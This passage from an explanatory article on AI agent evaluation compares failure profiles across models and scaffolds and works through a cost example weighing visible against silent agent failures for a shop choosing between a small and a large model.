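*Mingbird* (2026), a scaffold for small open models, addresses abandoned tasks by blocking an agent from finishing while a file is missing, a test fails or its plan is out of date. It blocked at least one attempt to finish in 40 runs, and only 4 of its runs ended with less than half credit. Each of the other scaffolds had between 23 and 44 such runs that ended without a crash or timeout. The scaffolds also differed in other ways, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to this check.

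A remedy can reduce failures without replacing them with others. In *BrainMem* (2026), adding memory to a GPT-4o agent in a simulated household cut the number of failures from 131 to 75. Planning and reasoning errors both fell substantially.

Lessons from past failures can help an agent on new tasks, but they seem to help less than they do when it retries the same task. In tests by Qi and colleagues, diagnosing a failure and retrying the same task raised success by 10.8% on average, while lessons from a few old failures raised it by 5.7% on tasks the agent had not attempted. An agent can also make similar errors again after receiving a lesson about them. In a 500-task run in *DeepEdu-F* (2026), 115 of 142 failures resembled at least one later failure, although the system had added lessons in between.

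### Choosing between two models

A failure profile can reverse the choice that a success score suggests. Suppose the clothing shop is choosing between a small and a large model to change orders. If the agent fails visibly, an employee spends $3 worth of time on the request. If it fails silently, the shop pays $40 on average for returns, replacements and lost customers. The expected cost per request is:

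cost of the run + visible failure rate × $3 + silent failure rate × $40

With invented figures for the two models, this gives:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful runs | 80% | 90% |
| Visible failures | 18% | 4% |
| Silent failures | 2% | 6% |
| Cost of the run | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| Expected cost of visible failures | $0.54 | $0.12 |
| Expected cost of silent failures | $0.80 | $2.40 |
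| **Total per request** | **$1.36** | **$2.72** |

The small model costs the shop half as much, even though it fails twice as often. It is cheaper as long as a silent failure costs more than $6. Below $6, its many visible failures cost more than it saves. The large model could easily be the better choice for a task such as suggesting product descriptions that an employee will edit anyway.

The example depends on the small model having fewer silent failures overall, not just a smaller proportion of failures that are silent. If the large model failed silently in 2% of runs, as the small one does, and visibly in 8%, it would cost $1.24 per request and be the better choice. A small model that often crashes may also be wrong more often when it does finish, as the smaller Qwen model was in *MM-ToolSandBox*.

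The shop can also use the profile to estimate what a remedy is worth. Suppose a check costs $0.10 per run, turns three quarters of silent failures into visible ones and raises no false alarms. It would save the shop about $1.57 per request with the large model and $0.46 with the small one. The small model would remain cheaper, but only by about $0.25.

To estimate these rates, the shop has to compare a sample of finished orders with what customers asked for, because error messages won't reveal the silent failures. In 200 trial requests per model, the shop would expect about 4 silent failures from the small model and 12 from the large one, so its estimate of the difference would be rough.

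### Do failure profiles carry over to other tasks and scaffolds?

Researchers could test whether failure profiles add useful information to scores by recording both for many models on one benchmark and using them to predict the models' results on another. The profiles would be useful if they made predictions for models left out of the fitting better than predictions from scores alone. No published study seems to have done this.

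Related evidence is mixed. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analysed about 10,000 runs of seven models, including three small Qwen3 models, and found that some failure patterns recurred across four benchmarks and several model families. But a pattern that most models share doesn't help to choose between them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) concludes from a review of earlier studies that accuracy on single function calls doesn't predict success on tool tasks with several turns. A low rate of malformed calls in a simple test may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model will do on a longer job.

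Changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model fails even when its score stays the same. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds on 39 tasks that involved reproducing scientific results. It failed seven tasks in each scaffold, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so the two sets of failures shared only one task. Some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

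Model rankings also transfer between scaffolds better on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a hard version of the same scientific benchmark and 0.15 on a web benchmark, although the second figure is very uncertain.

Specific weaknesses may be no more stable than overall scores. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) rewrote programs without changing what they do and measured how much worse coding agents then performed. A Qwen model's score fell by 0.2 points in one scaffold, the smallest drop of the four models tested, and by 5.5 points in another, the largest. However, *GuardianAgentBench* found that each type of failure made up nearly the same share of the total across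 three frameworks, so some profiles probably transfer between similar setups. A developer can check whether a published profile transfers by labelling the failures in a small sample of runs from the intended tasks and scaffold.
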